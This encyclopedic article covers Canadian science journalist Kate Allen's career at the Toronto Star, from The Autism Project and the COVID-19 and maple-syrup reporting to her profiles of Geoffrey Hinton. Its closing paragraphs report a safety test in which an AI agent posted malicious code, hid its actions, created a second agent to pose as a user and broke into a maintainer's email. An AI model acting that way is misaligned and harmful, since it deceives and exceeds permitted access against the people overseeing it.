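# Kate Allen's science and technology reporting at the Toronto Star

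## Education, the city desk and the science beat

Kate Allen is a Canadian journalist who joined the Toronto Star's science beat in 2012 and has covered fossils, jellyfish, whales and artificial intelligence. Her AI work is of interest mainly because it came early. In 2015 she profiled Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose research on neural networks (computer systems of connected simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections) prepared the way for today's AI, years before he publicly warned about the technology. Allen was then a general science reporter who had come up through local news, not an AI specialist.

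### Student reporting

Allen has an honours Bachelor of Arts from the University of King's College in Halifax and a Master of Journalism from the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. She studied twentieth-century philosophy in Halifax, according to *Kate Allen*, a short biography in The Thunderbird, the UBC journalism school's student newspaper. Neither degree is in science, but the biography lists science and the environment among her interests as a master's student.

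In her second year at UBC, Allen joined the International Reporting Program, which takes ten journalism students abroad to report on subjects that get little coverage. That year's project, on cheap shrimp, grew out of Allen's pitch to look at the real cost of the shrimp on all-you-can-eat platters, MediaShift (2010) reported.

The students went to Thailand, where they interviewed exploited Burmese migrants who worked in the shrimp industry. They also documented how runoff from the farms was affecting the country's reefs, and reported that shrimp farmers had contributed to the effects of the 2004 tsunami by clearing coastal forests.

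The students worked with The Globe and Mail, a national newspaper based in Toronto. They shared their interview transcripts with a print reporter and advised on what they had found in the field. This project was the program's second. The first, a documentary on Ghana made with the American public television series Frontline/World, had won an Emmy Award for investigative reporting in September 2010.

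UBC credits all ten students as a team and does not divide the work among them, so it is hard to say how much of the Thai reporting was Allen's own. The pitch is the only part attributed to her by name. In UBC's *Kate Allen, ’10*, an alumni profile with a short interview, she called the experience "boots-on-the-ground reporting" of a kind that no classroom offers, and "invaluable training for everything that came later".

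### From intern to science reporter

Allen graduated in 2010 and spent a summer as an intern at the Globe. She then did a year-long internship at the Star and gradually worked her way into a full-time job there. She told UBC that journalism school helped her get "ludicrously inconsequential internships" and freelance assignments, some only two weeks long, which slowly led to bigger things. She advised students to take every connection and internship the school could offer, because "you don't get a career just by showing up".

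Her first regular post at the Star was on the city desk, which handles local news and features. The paper then moved her to science and technology. A York University press release with a short biography of Allen, *BBC, Toronto Star journalists inaugural York Science Communicators in Residence* (2017), dates the move to 2012.

That date seems to conflict with the UBC profile, which gives Allen two years on the city desk. A summer at the Globe in 2010, a full year as an intern and then two more years would bring her to 2013. The two accounts agree if the two years on the city desk include the internship. They probably do, since York gives a specific year and UBC gives only lengths of time.

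The science job was part of the Star's foreign desk, at least at first, which may help explain why one of Allen's early science assignments was in Japan.

### The Autism Project

In the same year as the move, the Star published The Autism Project, a series on the lives of children, teenagers and adults with autism. Allen told UBC it was the work she was proudest of. The series had six main parts and many shorter articles. A member of the online forum Psychlinks, making_art, copied a list of fifteen headlines dated from 9 to 18 November 2012 to the forum.

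The main parts followed a life from childhood onward. The second was about parents trying to get a child diagnosed and treated. The third was about schools, where programs and services varied across Ontario and students with autism were often left to fend for themselves. Later articles turned to adults, covering a man who had spent years locked up before a community care centre took him on, employers who had opened jobs to people with autism, and an hour of autism awareness training for Toronto police. One article covered a study that offered early help to toddlers while they waited for an assessment, and another covered Toronto scientists studying how environmental "triggers" might affect the developing brain. Two pieces came from China.

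Eight reporters worked on the series. Allen's main story was about mothers of autistic children who discovered late in life that they were autistic too. It is probably the fifth part, which the Star ran on 17 November under a headline about mothers asking why scientists are missing girls. The list gives no bylines, but no other headline on it is close to the subject of Allen's story.

The story linked family life to a question about research. If scientists and doctors look for autism mainly in boys, some girls will grow up undiagnosed, and a few may recognize the condition in themselves only when their own child is diagnosed.

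Allen took four months to find the women who became her main characters and gain their trust, so she must have been working on the story by mid-July 2012. She told UBC that it was hard to write because she was "so invested in them". The result that mattered most to her was a thank-you letter from a mother who was struggling with similar symptoms and whose doctor had told her to read the article.

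The series made the Star one of six finalists for the Michener Award, the Canadian governor general's prize for public service journalism. Allen also mentioned a National Newspaper Awards nomination for the project. According to the Star's citation in the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *michener awards names 6 finalists public service journalism*, the series exposed how Ontario's health and social policies failed to meet the needs of people with autism at different stages of life. Some of the young people in it were homeless or in jail because services and funding were so scarce.

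The Michener Award gives weight to what reporting changes, and the citation is more cautious about the series' effects. It credits the series with starting an intense debate and putting treatment on the political agenda. Ontario was reviewing its children's services and "looking at ways to bridge gaps for young adults", which is well short of creating a new service. Other finalists that year had firmer results. Halifax's mayor chose not to run again after The Coast, a local weekly, investigated him over an estate he managed. British Columbia set up a program to reduce the risk from wood dust after The Vancouver Sun investigated explosions at sawmills. The Star's subject was larger, and a government could not settle it with one decision.

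The nomination went to the newspaper for a team's work. Allen's share was one of the six major stories, plus anything she contributed to the shorter pieces.

### The range of the beat

By 2017 the science beat had taken Allen to the fossil-filled badlands of Alberta, onto a jellyfish research cruise in Japan, to Google's artificial intelligence labs and inside a dead blue whale. York University listed these four assignments in a biography introducing Allen as a guest. It chose colourful examples, so the list shows the range of the beat better than it shows Allen's usual work.

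Allen spent a week one summer on a boat in Japan, working on a story about jellyfish invasions. UBC's *Student Work* page, which collects articles by people from the journalism school, includes one by Allen titled "The giant jellyfish invasion mystery", almost certainly the story from that trip. Like the shrimp project, the trip took her abroad to report on a change in the sea from the place where it was happening.

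The whale is probably one of two that washed ashore at Trout River and Rocky Harbour in Newfoundland and Labrador. Blue whales usually sink when they die, so the strandings gave scientists a rare chance to study them. According to *Out of the Depths*, from the Royal Ontario Museum (ROM) in Toronto, ROM scientists stripped the flesh from the carcasses and took the bones to Ontario. There the museum buried the bones in manure and removed the grease, which took two years in all, and prepared one skeleton for display.

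The Star was the media partner of the exhibition that followed, so it had a tie to the museum whose scientists it was writing about. Readers of its whale coverage should know about the tie, though it isn't evidence that it affected anything Allen wrote.

Three of the four assignments were fieldwork, which seems to have suited her. When a York interviewer later asked which subject she would choose for a PhD, she picked wildlife and conservation biology. She said she was jealous of people who spend their time in the field, and that the questions they study mattered to the future of Canada and its environment.

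### The York residency and the trouble with press releases

In October 2017 York University in Toronto announced that Allen and Matt McGrath, a BBC environment correspondent, would be its first two Science Communicators in Residence. The Faculty of Science had set up the program that year to recognize outstanding science journalists and promote good science communication. Visitors would spend time with the faculty's researchers, students and staff and look for untold stories. The researchers could learn from them how to explain their work.

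McGrath spoke about both sides of this exchange and hoped to help researchers understand the modern media. Allen spoke mostly about reporting. In the announcement, she called science journalism "a precious and increasingly scarce resource" and said she planned to use the time to deepen her expertise, meet more scientists and, above all, look for stories.

Her residency lasted five weeks. York announced it on 11 October, and York University (2017) published an interview with Allen on 15 November, when she had just finished. She must have started in early or mid October.

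Each day, Allen arrived on campus, got a coffee and went to as many meetings with researchers as she could, about two on a slow day and five on a busy one. At that rate, she would have had between 50 and 125 meetings in five working weeks. She did not get to everyone, and said she could have gone on for many more weeks.

Two laboratories stood out for her. The biologist Amro Zayed invited her to his lab and had each of his students describe their work in four minutes. The students raced to finish fastest, and Allen was impressed by how much they could fit in. She also met the chemist Cora Young and a team of atmospheric chemists, whose instruments include a very large smog chamber. She was also invited to a department meeting, which gave her a view of university science she had never really had before.

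Time without deadlines drew Allen to York. She said reporters at a daily newspaper don't really get it, and the lack of it affects which science reaches the public. When a study is about to come out, the journal or the researchers' university will often send reporters a press release with the main finding, some quotations and a person to call. A reporter can turn that into a short article within a day, and so can reporters at other newspapers who have the same release. Allen told York that relying on press releases was easy, but that she preferred unreported stories, which took more effort to find.

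Press releases also come out at the end of research, so they offer little about work that is still under way or laboratories that have published nothing lately. Allen went to the meetings to learn what the scientists were doing in more detail than she could get from releases or from her earlier phone calls with them.

She told York that she planned to base her beat on stories that do not come from press releases. She hoped to use what she had learned at York to write more in-depth features and fewer short stories about newly published studies.

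York had its own interest in the residency, since a reporter who spends five weeks with one university's scientists is likely to come away with stories about that university. The residency made Allen less dependent on press releases, but it did not widen the range of institutions she heard from. The time that features take was also a difficulty, because she was returning to a daily newspaper. Her story for The Autism Project had needed four months just to find its main characters and win their trust.

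## Pandemic and climate reporting, and the award nominations

After the York residency, Allen worked on two projects that fit her plan to write more in-depth features. In 2020 she was part of a team that reported how COVID-19 had spread through Toronto, and in 2024 she wrote a group of stories about climate change. Both projects made her a finalist in the National Newspaper Awards, which have honoured Canadian newspaper journalism every year since 1949.

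### Toronto's first wave of COVID-19

Allen worked on the COVID-19 project with Star staff reporters Jennifer Yang and Rachel Mendleson and Star data analyst Andrew Bailey.

In May 2020 Toronto Public Health published interactive online maps of the city's reported COVID-19 cases by neighbourhood. Eileen de Villa, the city's medical officer of health, said every neighbourhood had cases but the northwest and northeast had the most over the previous two weeks, according to Now Toronto's *Toronto releases maps showing COVID-19 hotspots*. The city's first patients had caught the virus while travelling.

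The maps showed where the cases were, but not why. A neighbourhood can have many cases just because many people live there, so a fair comparison uses cases per resident. Even then, a reporter can't tell from a poor neighbourhood's high rate alone whether its poorer residents were the ones who got sick, or whether people caught the virus at work, at home or on a bus.

*Toronto’s COVID-19 divide*, published by the Toronto Star in June 2020, examined why the virus had hit the city's northwest corner hardest. Star reporters reviewed data and earlier studies and interviewed more than 40 people, including residents, health workers and officials. They called their findings "clues" to how the virus had got into the hardest-hit areas, a suitably modest word because Toronto Public Health was still investigating the same question.

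The officials they spoke to treated the problem as one that long predated the pandemic. De Villa suggested that many of the remedies were beyond her department's control. A health department can't raise people's wages or find them bigger apartments. Joe Cressy, who chaired the city's board of health, said that "all levels of government have failed to do enough".

On 3 July, *Toronto’s COVID-19 divide stretches beyond regional boundaries* (Yang, Mendleson and Bailey, 2020) followed up by reporting that the city's northwest corner was part of a larger area of vulnerability that continued outside Toronto. Anyone who looked only at the city's own maps would have mistaken part of the hot spot for the whole. Allen did not share the byline, so the article shows how the project developed but isn't evidence of her own work.

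All four journalists were finalists for Explanatory Work in the 2020 National Newspaper Awards, which credited them with using graphics, maps and analysis to "upend assumptions about how COVID-19’s first wave spread through Toronto" (National Newspaper Awards, 2021). The June article is almost certainly part of that work, since its subject and date match and three of the four wrote its sequel.

The citation does not specify the assumptions. The most likely one is that the virus threatened everyone in the city roughly equally, and that the same lockdown protected everyone equally. But Toronto's cases became more concentrated in poorer areas as the wave went on, probably because the virus had arrived with travellers and then spread among people who had to leave home to work or who lived in crowded housing.

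Tristan Péloquin of La Presse, a Montreal newspaper, won the category for explaining the risks of artificial intelligence technologies such as facial recognition. The third finalist was a Globe and Mail team, Kathy Tomlinson and Grant Robertson, who used public health documents to examine how well the federal government followed its own pandemic plans.

Nearly half of that year's 66 finalists had done work related to the pandemic, and 10 of the 22 winning entries were mostly or entirely about it. Allen's team lost to an entry on another subject. The Star won the Business award for an investigation by four other journalists that found higher COVID-19 death rates in for-profit homes than in other long-term care.

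### The maple syrup reserve

By 2024 Allen was writing about climate change. Her main story on maple syrup appeared on 25 March, during the syrup-making season. It opened with billboards and bus-stop ads urging people in Toronto to eat more syrup, as if there would always be enough, under a sun much too warm for the season. In *Warm winters sapping stores of maple syrup*, Allen (2024) reported that Quebec's strategic reserve, which can hold 133 million pounds, was down to 6.9 million, or about 5 per cent of its capacity.

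The reserve is three very large warehouses that typically hold tens of thousands of barrels. Shops sell syrup all year, but producers make a year's supply in a few weeks, and the size of the crop depends on the weather in those weeks. Quebec's producers' association, which also controls how much the province produces, therefore stores the surplus from good years and sells it in bad ones. It keeps the reserve to limit swings in price and supply, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Statistical overview of the Canadian maple industry, 2024*.

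The maple syrup reserve had fallen quickly. Newser's *The Planet's Only Maple Syrup Reserve Is Very, Very Low*, an American summary that quoted the Star's description of the reserve as "near empty", put it at more than 103 million pounds in 2020. The association told Logan (2021), in *There’s a global maple syrup shortage*, that the reserve still held 100 million pounds in the spring of 2021, but that it expected less than half of the stockpile to be left by early 2022.

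Part of the reason was that people stuck at home during the pandemic bought more syrup. Canadian exports rose 20 per cent in 2020, Global News reported. The association told Logan that global sales rose almost 37 per cent over about a year, but that figure covers a different period and isn't limited to exports. A warm winter then cut the 2021 season short, and the association released about 50 million pounds from the reserve to meet demand.

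Allen's article gave both causes, a couple of warm winters and the jump in demand. The headline in the printed paper mentioned only the winters.

Warm weather matters because sap runs when the temperature keeps crossing the freezing point. As a maple freezes at night, the pressure inside the wood drops and the tree draws water up from its roots. When it thaws the next day, the pressure rises and pushes sap out through any hole in the trunk, including a producer's tap hole. A tree gives no sap if it stays frozen and very little if it never freezes.

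The number of these freezing nights and thawing days therefore matters more to a producer than the winter's average temperature. A mild winter can bring them early, so producers who tap on the usual date miss the first sap. It can also end the season early, because sap makes poor syrup once the buds start to open. ClimateData.ca lists cold winter temperatures, freeze-thaw cycles and the date of the last spring frost among the factors that affect syrup. Canada is warming nearly twice as fast as the global average, and fastest in winter.

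It is harder to blame climate change for any one bad harvest. Newser noted that warm springs reduced production in 2021 and 2023, but 2019 and 2020 had set records, and experts considered such swings normal. The association created the reserve around 2000 because of these swings. Its deputy head did not expect an immediate shortage or a jump in prices, even with the stock at its lowest since 2008.

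Allen quoted the same official, Simon Doré-Ouellet, as saying that "we really, really need a good production year". Canada went on to have a record harvest in 2024, and Quebec's harvest rose by 92 per cent from the year before, to 18 million gallons, according to Statistics Canada. A gallon of syrup weighs about 13 pounds, so Quebec's crop rose from roughly 120 million pounds to nearly 240 million. A full reserve would have held more syrup than Quebec made in 2023.

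The warm weather early in 2024 that had worried producers in March lengthened the season for some in Ontario, where production rose by about a fifth. Quebec's crop was larger partly because of better weather and partly because the province had more taps in its trees than in 2023.

None of this makes Allen's article wrong. The stock was low and producers were worried when she wrote it, midway through a season whose outcome nobody yet knew. A mild winter raises the risk of a poor year but, as the record harvest showed, doesn't guarantee one.

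Demand has since become the more pressing problem. Global News (2026) reported that by March 2026 international demand had risen 19 per cent in a year and Quebec was drawing on the reserve again. The association had authorized seven million new taps in 2025 and expected them to add 20 million pounds a year by 2028. If warming makes harvests less reliable while sales keep growing, Quebec will need to draw on the reserve more and will have fewer good years to refill it.

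### Berries, grapes and the zoo

The National Newspaper Awards' *2024 Winners and Finalists* lists five stories by Allen under her nomination for climate reporting, including the maple syrup story. Another, judging by its headline, was about why people were talking about running out of syrup. The other three were about a food project funded by Galen Weston's family foundation, grapes that could help Ontario winemakers cope with climate change, and the Toronto Zoo's plan to solve a problem described in the headline as an "identity crisis".

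The Weston family controls Loblaw, Canada's largest grocery company. The family's foundation runs the Homegrown Innovation Challenge, a competition to find ways of growing berries in Canada outside the normal season. Canada imports as much as 80 per cent of its fresh produce, according to the Weston Family Foundation's *The Homegrown Innovation Challenge positions Canada as a leader* (2022), which leaves the country exposed when drought or another disruption hits its suppliers.

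According to Toronto Metropolitan University (2025), the foundation wants a system that can produce berries all year, at scale and at a competitive price. By June 2025, after Allen's story, the challenge had reached a phase that gives teams three years to show that their methods work on a large scale. One of the technologies is a low-cost pollination method for growers who face a decline in bees.

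The grape story was about which vines to plant, a choice winemakers must make years in advance because vines take time to grow. Chardonnay and other famous varieties belong to the European species *Vitis vinifera*. Hybrids cross it with other species, often North American ones, and many survive cold that would kill a European vine. Allen's headline quoted someone saying "nobody cares that it’s not Chardonnay".

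Growers may care more than that. European vines still dominate Canadian vineyards and are gaining ground even in Quebec and Nova Scotia, where hybrids are common, according to the wine writer Janet Dorozynski in *Hybrids in Canada*. She doubted that hybrids were the future of Canadian wine for now, but expected them to remain important in places with extreme weather. Both views can be right, because a hardier grape can save an Ontario grower's crop in a bad winter even if most growers in the country prefer another grape.

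Four of the five stories are about food or drink, and the berry and grape stories are about adapting to a warmer climate rather than cutting emissions. Writing about food is a practical way for a general newspaper to cover climate change, since many readers who would skip an article about average temperatures will read one about pancakes. The approach also fits what Allen told York in 2017 about finding stories outside press releases, and none of the five headlines is about a new study.

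### How the awards work

Allen's climate stories made her one of three finalists for the 2024 Joan Hollobon Award for Beat Reporting, which goes to a journalist who has followed one subject over time. The judges called her work "rigorous and compelling". Susan Clairmont of the Hamilton Spectator won for her court reporting. The other finalist was Daniel Renaud of La Presse, who covered police and organized crime.

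A panel of three judges picks the finalists and the winner in each category. For 2024, 69 of the 864 entries from 82 news organizations became finalists across 23 categories, according to the National Newspaper Awards' *Toronto Star wins Project of the Year for Alice Munro coverage* (2025). That is three per category, including the winner, or about 8 per cent of all entries. For 2020, about 7 per cent of entries became finalists.

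A nomination means that three judges thought an entry was among the best three in its category. But they can only choose from what people send in, and an entry for beat reporting includes only some of the work a journalist published that year. The judges also have no common scale for comparing a story about syrup with one about a murder trial, so another panel might have put the same three finalists in a different order.

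A nomination also doesn't mean that every fact in a story is right or that the story led to change, which counts for more in the Michener Award.

Allen has at least three National Newspaper Awards nominations, counting the one she mentioned for The Autism Project. She shared the first two with colleagues. The 2024 nomination was for her work alone, which makes it the best evidence of how other journalists rate her as an individual reporter.

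She did not win in 2020 or 2024. She was not among the finalists announced by the National Newspaper Awards (2023) for 2022 or by the National Newspaper Awards (2026) for 2025. We can't tell from those four years whether she has ever won a journalism award, since she has been at the Star for much longer and there are other prizes. Her absence from a list is also weak evidence about her work that year, because judges considered 927 entries for 2025 and a journalist who doesn't enter can't be a finalist.

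### Latest known role

The awards list and the byline on the maple syrup story connect Allen with the Star but don't give her job title. The nomination for beat reporting suggests that climate change was her main subject in 2024, or at least one she returned to often. Her colleagues covered it too, and three of them were finalists the same year for a series on electric vehicles. She still wrote about artificial intelligence, including an article on Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize that October.

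The latest dated evidence that she worked at the Star is the awards announcement of 25 April 2025, which recognized work from the year before.

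## Reporting on Geoffrey Hinton and artificial intelligence

Allen's two best-known articles about artificial intelligence are about Geoffrey Hinton. The first, a long profile in April 2015, described how his research on neural networks had gone from an unpopular idea to a business for Google. She wrote the second in October 2024, after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. By then he was warning that artificial intelligence might escape human control.

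### The 2015 profile

The profile opened with Hinton, then 64, leaving his home in Toronto's Annex neighbourhood three summers earlier to become an intern at Google. He received a propeller beanie with "Noogler" on it and went to orientation sessions with millennials, who seemed to regard him, in his words, as a "geriatric imbecile". The University of Toronto (2015) reposted this opening under the article's title, *How a Toronto professor's research revolutionized artificial intelligence*.

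Google bought Hinton's neural network company in 2013, according to *Geoffrey Hinton*, a biography from the Vector Institute, the Toronto research institute he helped found. The Star's summary of the profile mentioned a $400-million boost from Google to neural network research. This figure is probably the reported price of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Siegel (2015) shared the summary on the robotics site Robohub in *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence*.

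Allen wrote the story without a new study to prompt it. She later told YFile, York University's news site, that she liked to focus on work outside press releases, and this story was an early example.

The fullest account of the rest of the profile is *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* (2015), a blog post by Cynthia Murrell for ArnoldIT. According to Murrell, Allen explained what gives deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) its advantage, and why "machine learning" is a better term than "AI". Allen also gave several examples of deep learning's uses and traced its history from Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1958, through a period of skepticism, to its success.

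### How a network learns

Rosenblatt's network, the perceptron, learned from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. For instance, a single artificial unit can learn from a syrup producer's diary that maple sap runs when a thawing day follows a freezing night.

The unit has two inputs, one for a freezing night and one for a thawing day. Each input is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds the two results and predicts sap if the total is more than 1. If it predicts sap and none comes, it subtracts 0.3 from the strength of every connection whose input was 1. If it misses a day when sap ran, it adds 0.3 to those strengths instead.

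Suppose the freeze connection starts at 0 and the thaw connection at 1.2.

| Diary entry | Total | Prediction | What happened | Freeze strength afterwards | Thaw strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaw only | 1.2 | Sap | No sap | 0 | 0.9 |
| Freeze and thaw | 0.9 | No sap | Sap | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Thaw only | 1.2 | Sap | No sap | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Freeze and thaw | 1.2 | Sap | Sap | 0.3 | 0.9 |

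After three corrections, the unit gives the correct answer for every kind of day, including days with only a freeze (a total of 0.3) and days with neither (0). Nobody gave it the rule, and everything it has learned is stored in two numbers, 0.3 and 0.9.

A single unit can't learn everything, however. Suppose the producer wants it to pick out days with a freeze or a thaw but not both. Each connection would have to be stronger than 1, so that one input was enough for a yes. But then a day with both would total more than 2, and the unit would output yes for that day as well. No pair of strengths works, whatever the threshold.

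A second layer solves the problem. An extra unit can detect days with both events and cancel the wrong answer by sending a strong negative signal to the final unit. Training the extra unit is the hard part, because the diary shows only whether the final answer was right.

In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton described the history of the field as a sixty-year battle. One side thought intelligence was using rules to manipulate symbols. The other, which included Hinton, thought it was learning the strengths of connections. Networks with a single layer of features lost badly in the 1960s.

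In the 1980s researchers began to use back-propagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. This made it possible to train several layers. Hinton recalled "lots of hype plus a few real applications", and in the 1990s most scientists lost interest again. Onstad (2018) writes in *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple—they all studied under this guy* that Hinton was an outsider in AI research for more than 30 years.

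### Why the networks came back

In Allen's account, the recovery began in 2006, when Hinton and a PhD student, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, published two papers showing that very large networks, once too slow to be useful, could work much faster. The new networks had more layers, so researchers began to call the method deep learning. Hinton wrote one of his best-known papers of that year with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh.

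The method trained a network one layer at a time. The first layer learned to recognize common patterns in the data, the second learned patterns among those patterns, and so on. Back-propagation then adjusted the whole network, starting from useful connections instead of random ones.

Researchers then gave deep networks huge data sets and ran them on graphics processing units, chips originally built for video games. These chips draw a game by doing the same simple arithmetic for many points on the screen at once, and a neural network similarly has to multiply and add for many connections. The size of the data sets mattered because a large network can memorize a small set of examples and then fail on new ones.

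With these additions, Allen wrote, deep networks began to beat traditional machine learning systems that researchers "had tweaked for decades".

The data and chips may have mattered more than the 2006 papers. Onstad dates the proof that Hinton was right to 2012, probably because Hinton and two students won a major image recognition contest that year. Their network had many layers and was trained on a very large set of labelled pictures using two graphics processors, but it did not use the papers' layer-by-layer training. The papers' main effect was perhaps to persuade other researchers that deep networks were worth another try.

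### CIFAR's part

Allen wrote that people in machine learning would credit one or all of Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun with keeping neural network research alive. She added that the three scientists were likely to credit the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

CIFAR creates research programs on ambitious topics and funds them with public and private money. Allen explained that this gives scientists more time to work on those topics and brings together experts from different disciplines. Such support helps most when people study something unfashionable, because other scientists usually judge grant applications and few of them will favour an approach they think has already failed.

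The dates fit this account. Hinton became a CIFAR fellow around the time he moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, and he directed CIFAR's program on neural computation from 2004 to 2013, according to the Vector Institute. The 2006 papers came early in the program, which was still running when his team won the contest in 2012.

But the praise came from scientists with ties to the funder, and CIFAR was not Hinton's only support. He was a professor in Toronto for most of the lean years, and from 1998 to 2001 he set up a neuroscience unit at University College London. It's hard to know what would have happened to the field without CIFAR.

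Siegel wrote that Allen's profile illustrated the importance of funding basic research and "not always being focused on the applied". Hinton made a similar point after his Nobel Prize, telling reporters that he could not have done his work without support for curiosity-based research, which he said Canada was good at providing. *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story*, published by the regional promoter Toronto Global, also draws on the story, presenting the freedom to ignore research trends as one of the city's advantages.

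### Worries about AI in 2015

According to Murrell, Allen also described both sides of the debate over whether we develop AI "at our peril". In the passage on work that Murrell quoted, Allen wrote that some people in the field believed AI would "augment, not replace" human workers. Algorithms would take over rote tasks, such as memorizing legal precedents, freeing people for higher-order thinking. Others thought machines could do every task better except creative ones.

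The second group's view is much worse for workers. A lawyer who no longer has to memorize precedents still has a job if clients need a person's judgment. If machines are better at everything except creative work, they can take over judgment too. Chatbots and image generators have since made the exception for creative work look doubtful.

In November 2026, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be a good thing if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He probably still thought so when Allen profiled him.

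### Google, the Vector Institute and Hinton's change of role

Allen visited Google's artificial intelligence labs before October 2017, when YFile mentioned the trip in a biography of her. She may have gone there for the profile, which covered Hinton's work at the company, but the biography doesn't date the trip or name an article.

The Vector Institute opened in Toronto in 2017 with Hinton as its chief scientific adviser, and he left Google in May 2023. Both events would have suited Allen's beat, but it isn't clear whether she wrote about either.

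Hinton said on Twitter that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, according to CTV News' *Toronto's pioneer of artificial intelligence quits Google to openly discuss dangers*. One of his concerns was what "bad actors" might do with deep learning.

He did not call for an end to the research. That June he told a technology conference in Toronto that progress in AI was inevitable and probably good, but that people "seriously ought to worry" about limiting its bad side effects (Hemmadi, 2023, *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*). In a University of Toronto video the same year, he urged young researchers to work on AI safety.

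His departure changed what a reporter might ask him. In 2015 a story focused on him and how a technology had come to work. By 2024 journalists also wanted his opinion on where it would lead, a harder question on which other experts disagreed with him.

### The Nobel Prize

On 8 October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton University. The prize honoured discoveries that used tools from physics to make machine learning possible, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics*.

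Hopfield's network can store an image and reconstruct it from a damaged copy. Every possible pattern of active and inactive units has a value called its energy, and the stored images are patterns with low energy. Given a damaged image, the network switches units on or off one at a time, lowering the energy at each step, until it reaches a stored pattern.

Hinton based the Boltzmann machine on this network, adding randomness. Its units sometimes switch in a way that raises the energy, so the machine keeps moving between patterns instead of stopping at the first low-energy one. Low-energy patterns are still the most common, because the machine produces a pattern of energy *E* with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* sets how random the switching is.

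Training changes the connections until the patterns the machine produces on its own resemble the examples. The machine can then classify images or generate new ones of the same kind.

A simpler version, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has no connections between units in the same layer, which makes it much quicker to train. Hinton used it for the 2006 layer-by-layer method. So the prize was for an earlier part of the research that Allen had described nine years before.

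The Star put Hinton's Nobel Prize on its front page, according to the University of Toronto's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. A Star newsletter said Allen's article "chronicles Hinton's fascinating life" and his "urgent warning". A blogger reposted the newsletter two days after the prize as *Toronto star warns of AI* (2024).

Hinton dropped physics after his first year at university because, he said, he couldn't do the complicated math. He earned a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978. Before moving to Toronto, he worked in Sussex and San Diego and spent five years at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The University of Toronto attributes much of his research to a desire to understand the human brain.

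The newsletter's warning came from a remark Hinton had made earlier in 2024: "These things could get smarter than us and might go rogue." He added that this was real, not science fiction.

The newsletter also listed more immediate dangers that Hinton had described to reporters, from "fake videos corrupting elections" to sophisticated cyberattacks. He wanted more guardrails against such misuse. These remarks appear in a separate note below the description of Allen's article, so they may come from another Star story. Another note said Hinton had criticized Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, for closing the Science Centre, which Hinton had offered $1 million to help repair.

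People use AI to make fake videos and carry out cyberattacks, and laws and better security can help against both. A law that punishes misuse would do little about an AI system that went rogue, because the system would be acting against its builders' wishes and they might have intended no harm.

The newsletter called Hinton's message "grim", but that week he also told The Globe and Mail that AI would do "tremendous good", particularly in health care, and that this was why nobody would ever stop its development. For him the question was whether people could keep it safe.

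### Paris Marx's objection

After the prize, the Star asked the technology critic Paris Marx for a commentary, which Marx republished on the website Disconnect. Marx agreed that Hinton deserved recognition for his research but thought his claims about risk could distract people from the harm AI was already doing.

Marx began with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It understood nothing that its users typed, but Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of seeing human traits in software and overestimating what it can do.

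Marx thought Hinton had fallen for the same illusion. He understood Hinton to argue that because neural networks copy some features of the brain, they work in a similar way, already understand something and will eventually become more intelligent than people. Marx disagreed, citing the linguist Emily M. Bender, who holds that a chatbot can produce text with no meaning behind it.

Marx also argued that AI's existing harms should take priority. Companies and governments were already using AI in ways that hurt marginalized people, and the technology harmed the environment. In May 2023 CNN asked Hinton about such concerns, and he replied that they "weren't as existentially serious" as his own. Bender told Marx that people like Hinton would rather fight an imaginary villain than look at their own part in present harms.

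The argument about priorities is the better of the two. It would still apply if Hinton were right about the distant future, because a newspaper has limited space and a government has limited time. The CNN remark also supports it. Hinton talked about elections and cyberattacks after the prize, so he wasn't ignoring near-term danger altogether, but Marx had other harms in mind.

The comparison with ELIZA is weaker. It shows that a program can fool people, but not that every program that seems capable is fooling them. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand, while a modern chatbot learns its connections from enormous amounts of text and can do things its makers never programmed. A program might also do great damage without understanding anything in Bender's sense.

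Hinton does not seem to have replied to Marx directly. He had rejected the charge of science fiction in 2023 and 2024, before the commentary appeared.

Marx was criticizing Hinton, not Allen, and the warnings in her Nobel coverage are Hinton's. A reporter can think a laureate's fears are news without sharing them, just as the Star could publish Marx's commentary without agreeing with it. Still, Marx's complaint matters for profiles of scientists, which naturally give the most room to their subjects' opinions.

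Field reported from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that by November 2026 Hinton believed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was closer than he had ever thought and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. The other speaker, former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on the software site GitHub.

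When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the code was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Marx had written in 2024 that Hinton's fears were still science fiction. This case is far from a threat to human survival, but an AI system did deceive a person who was obstructing it.
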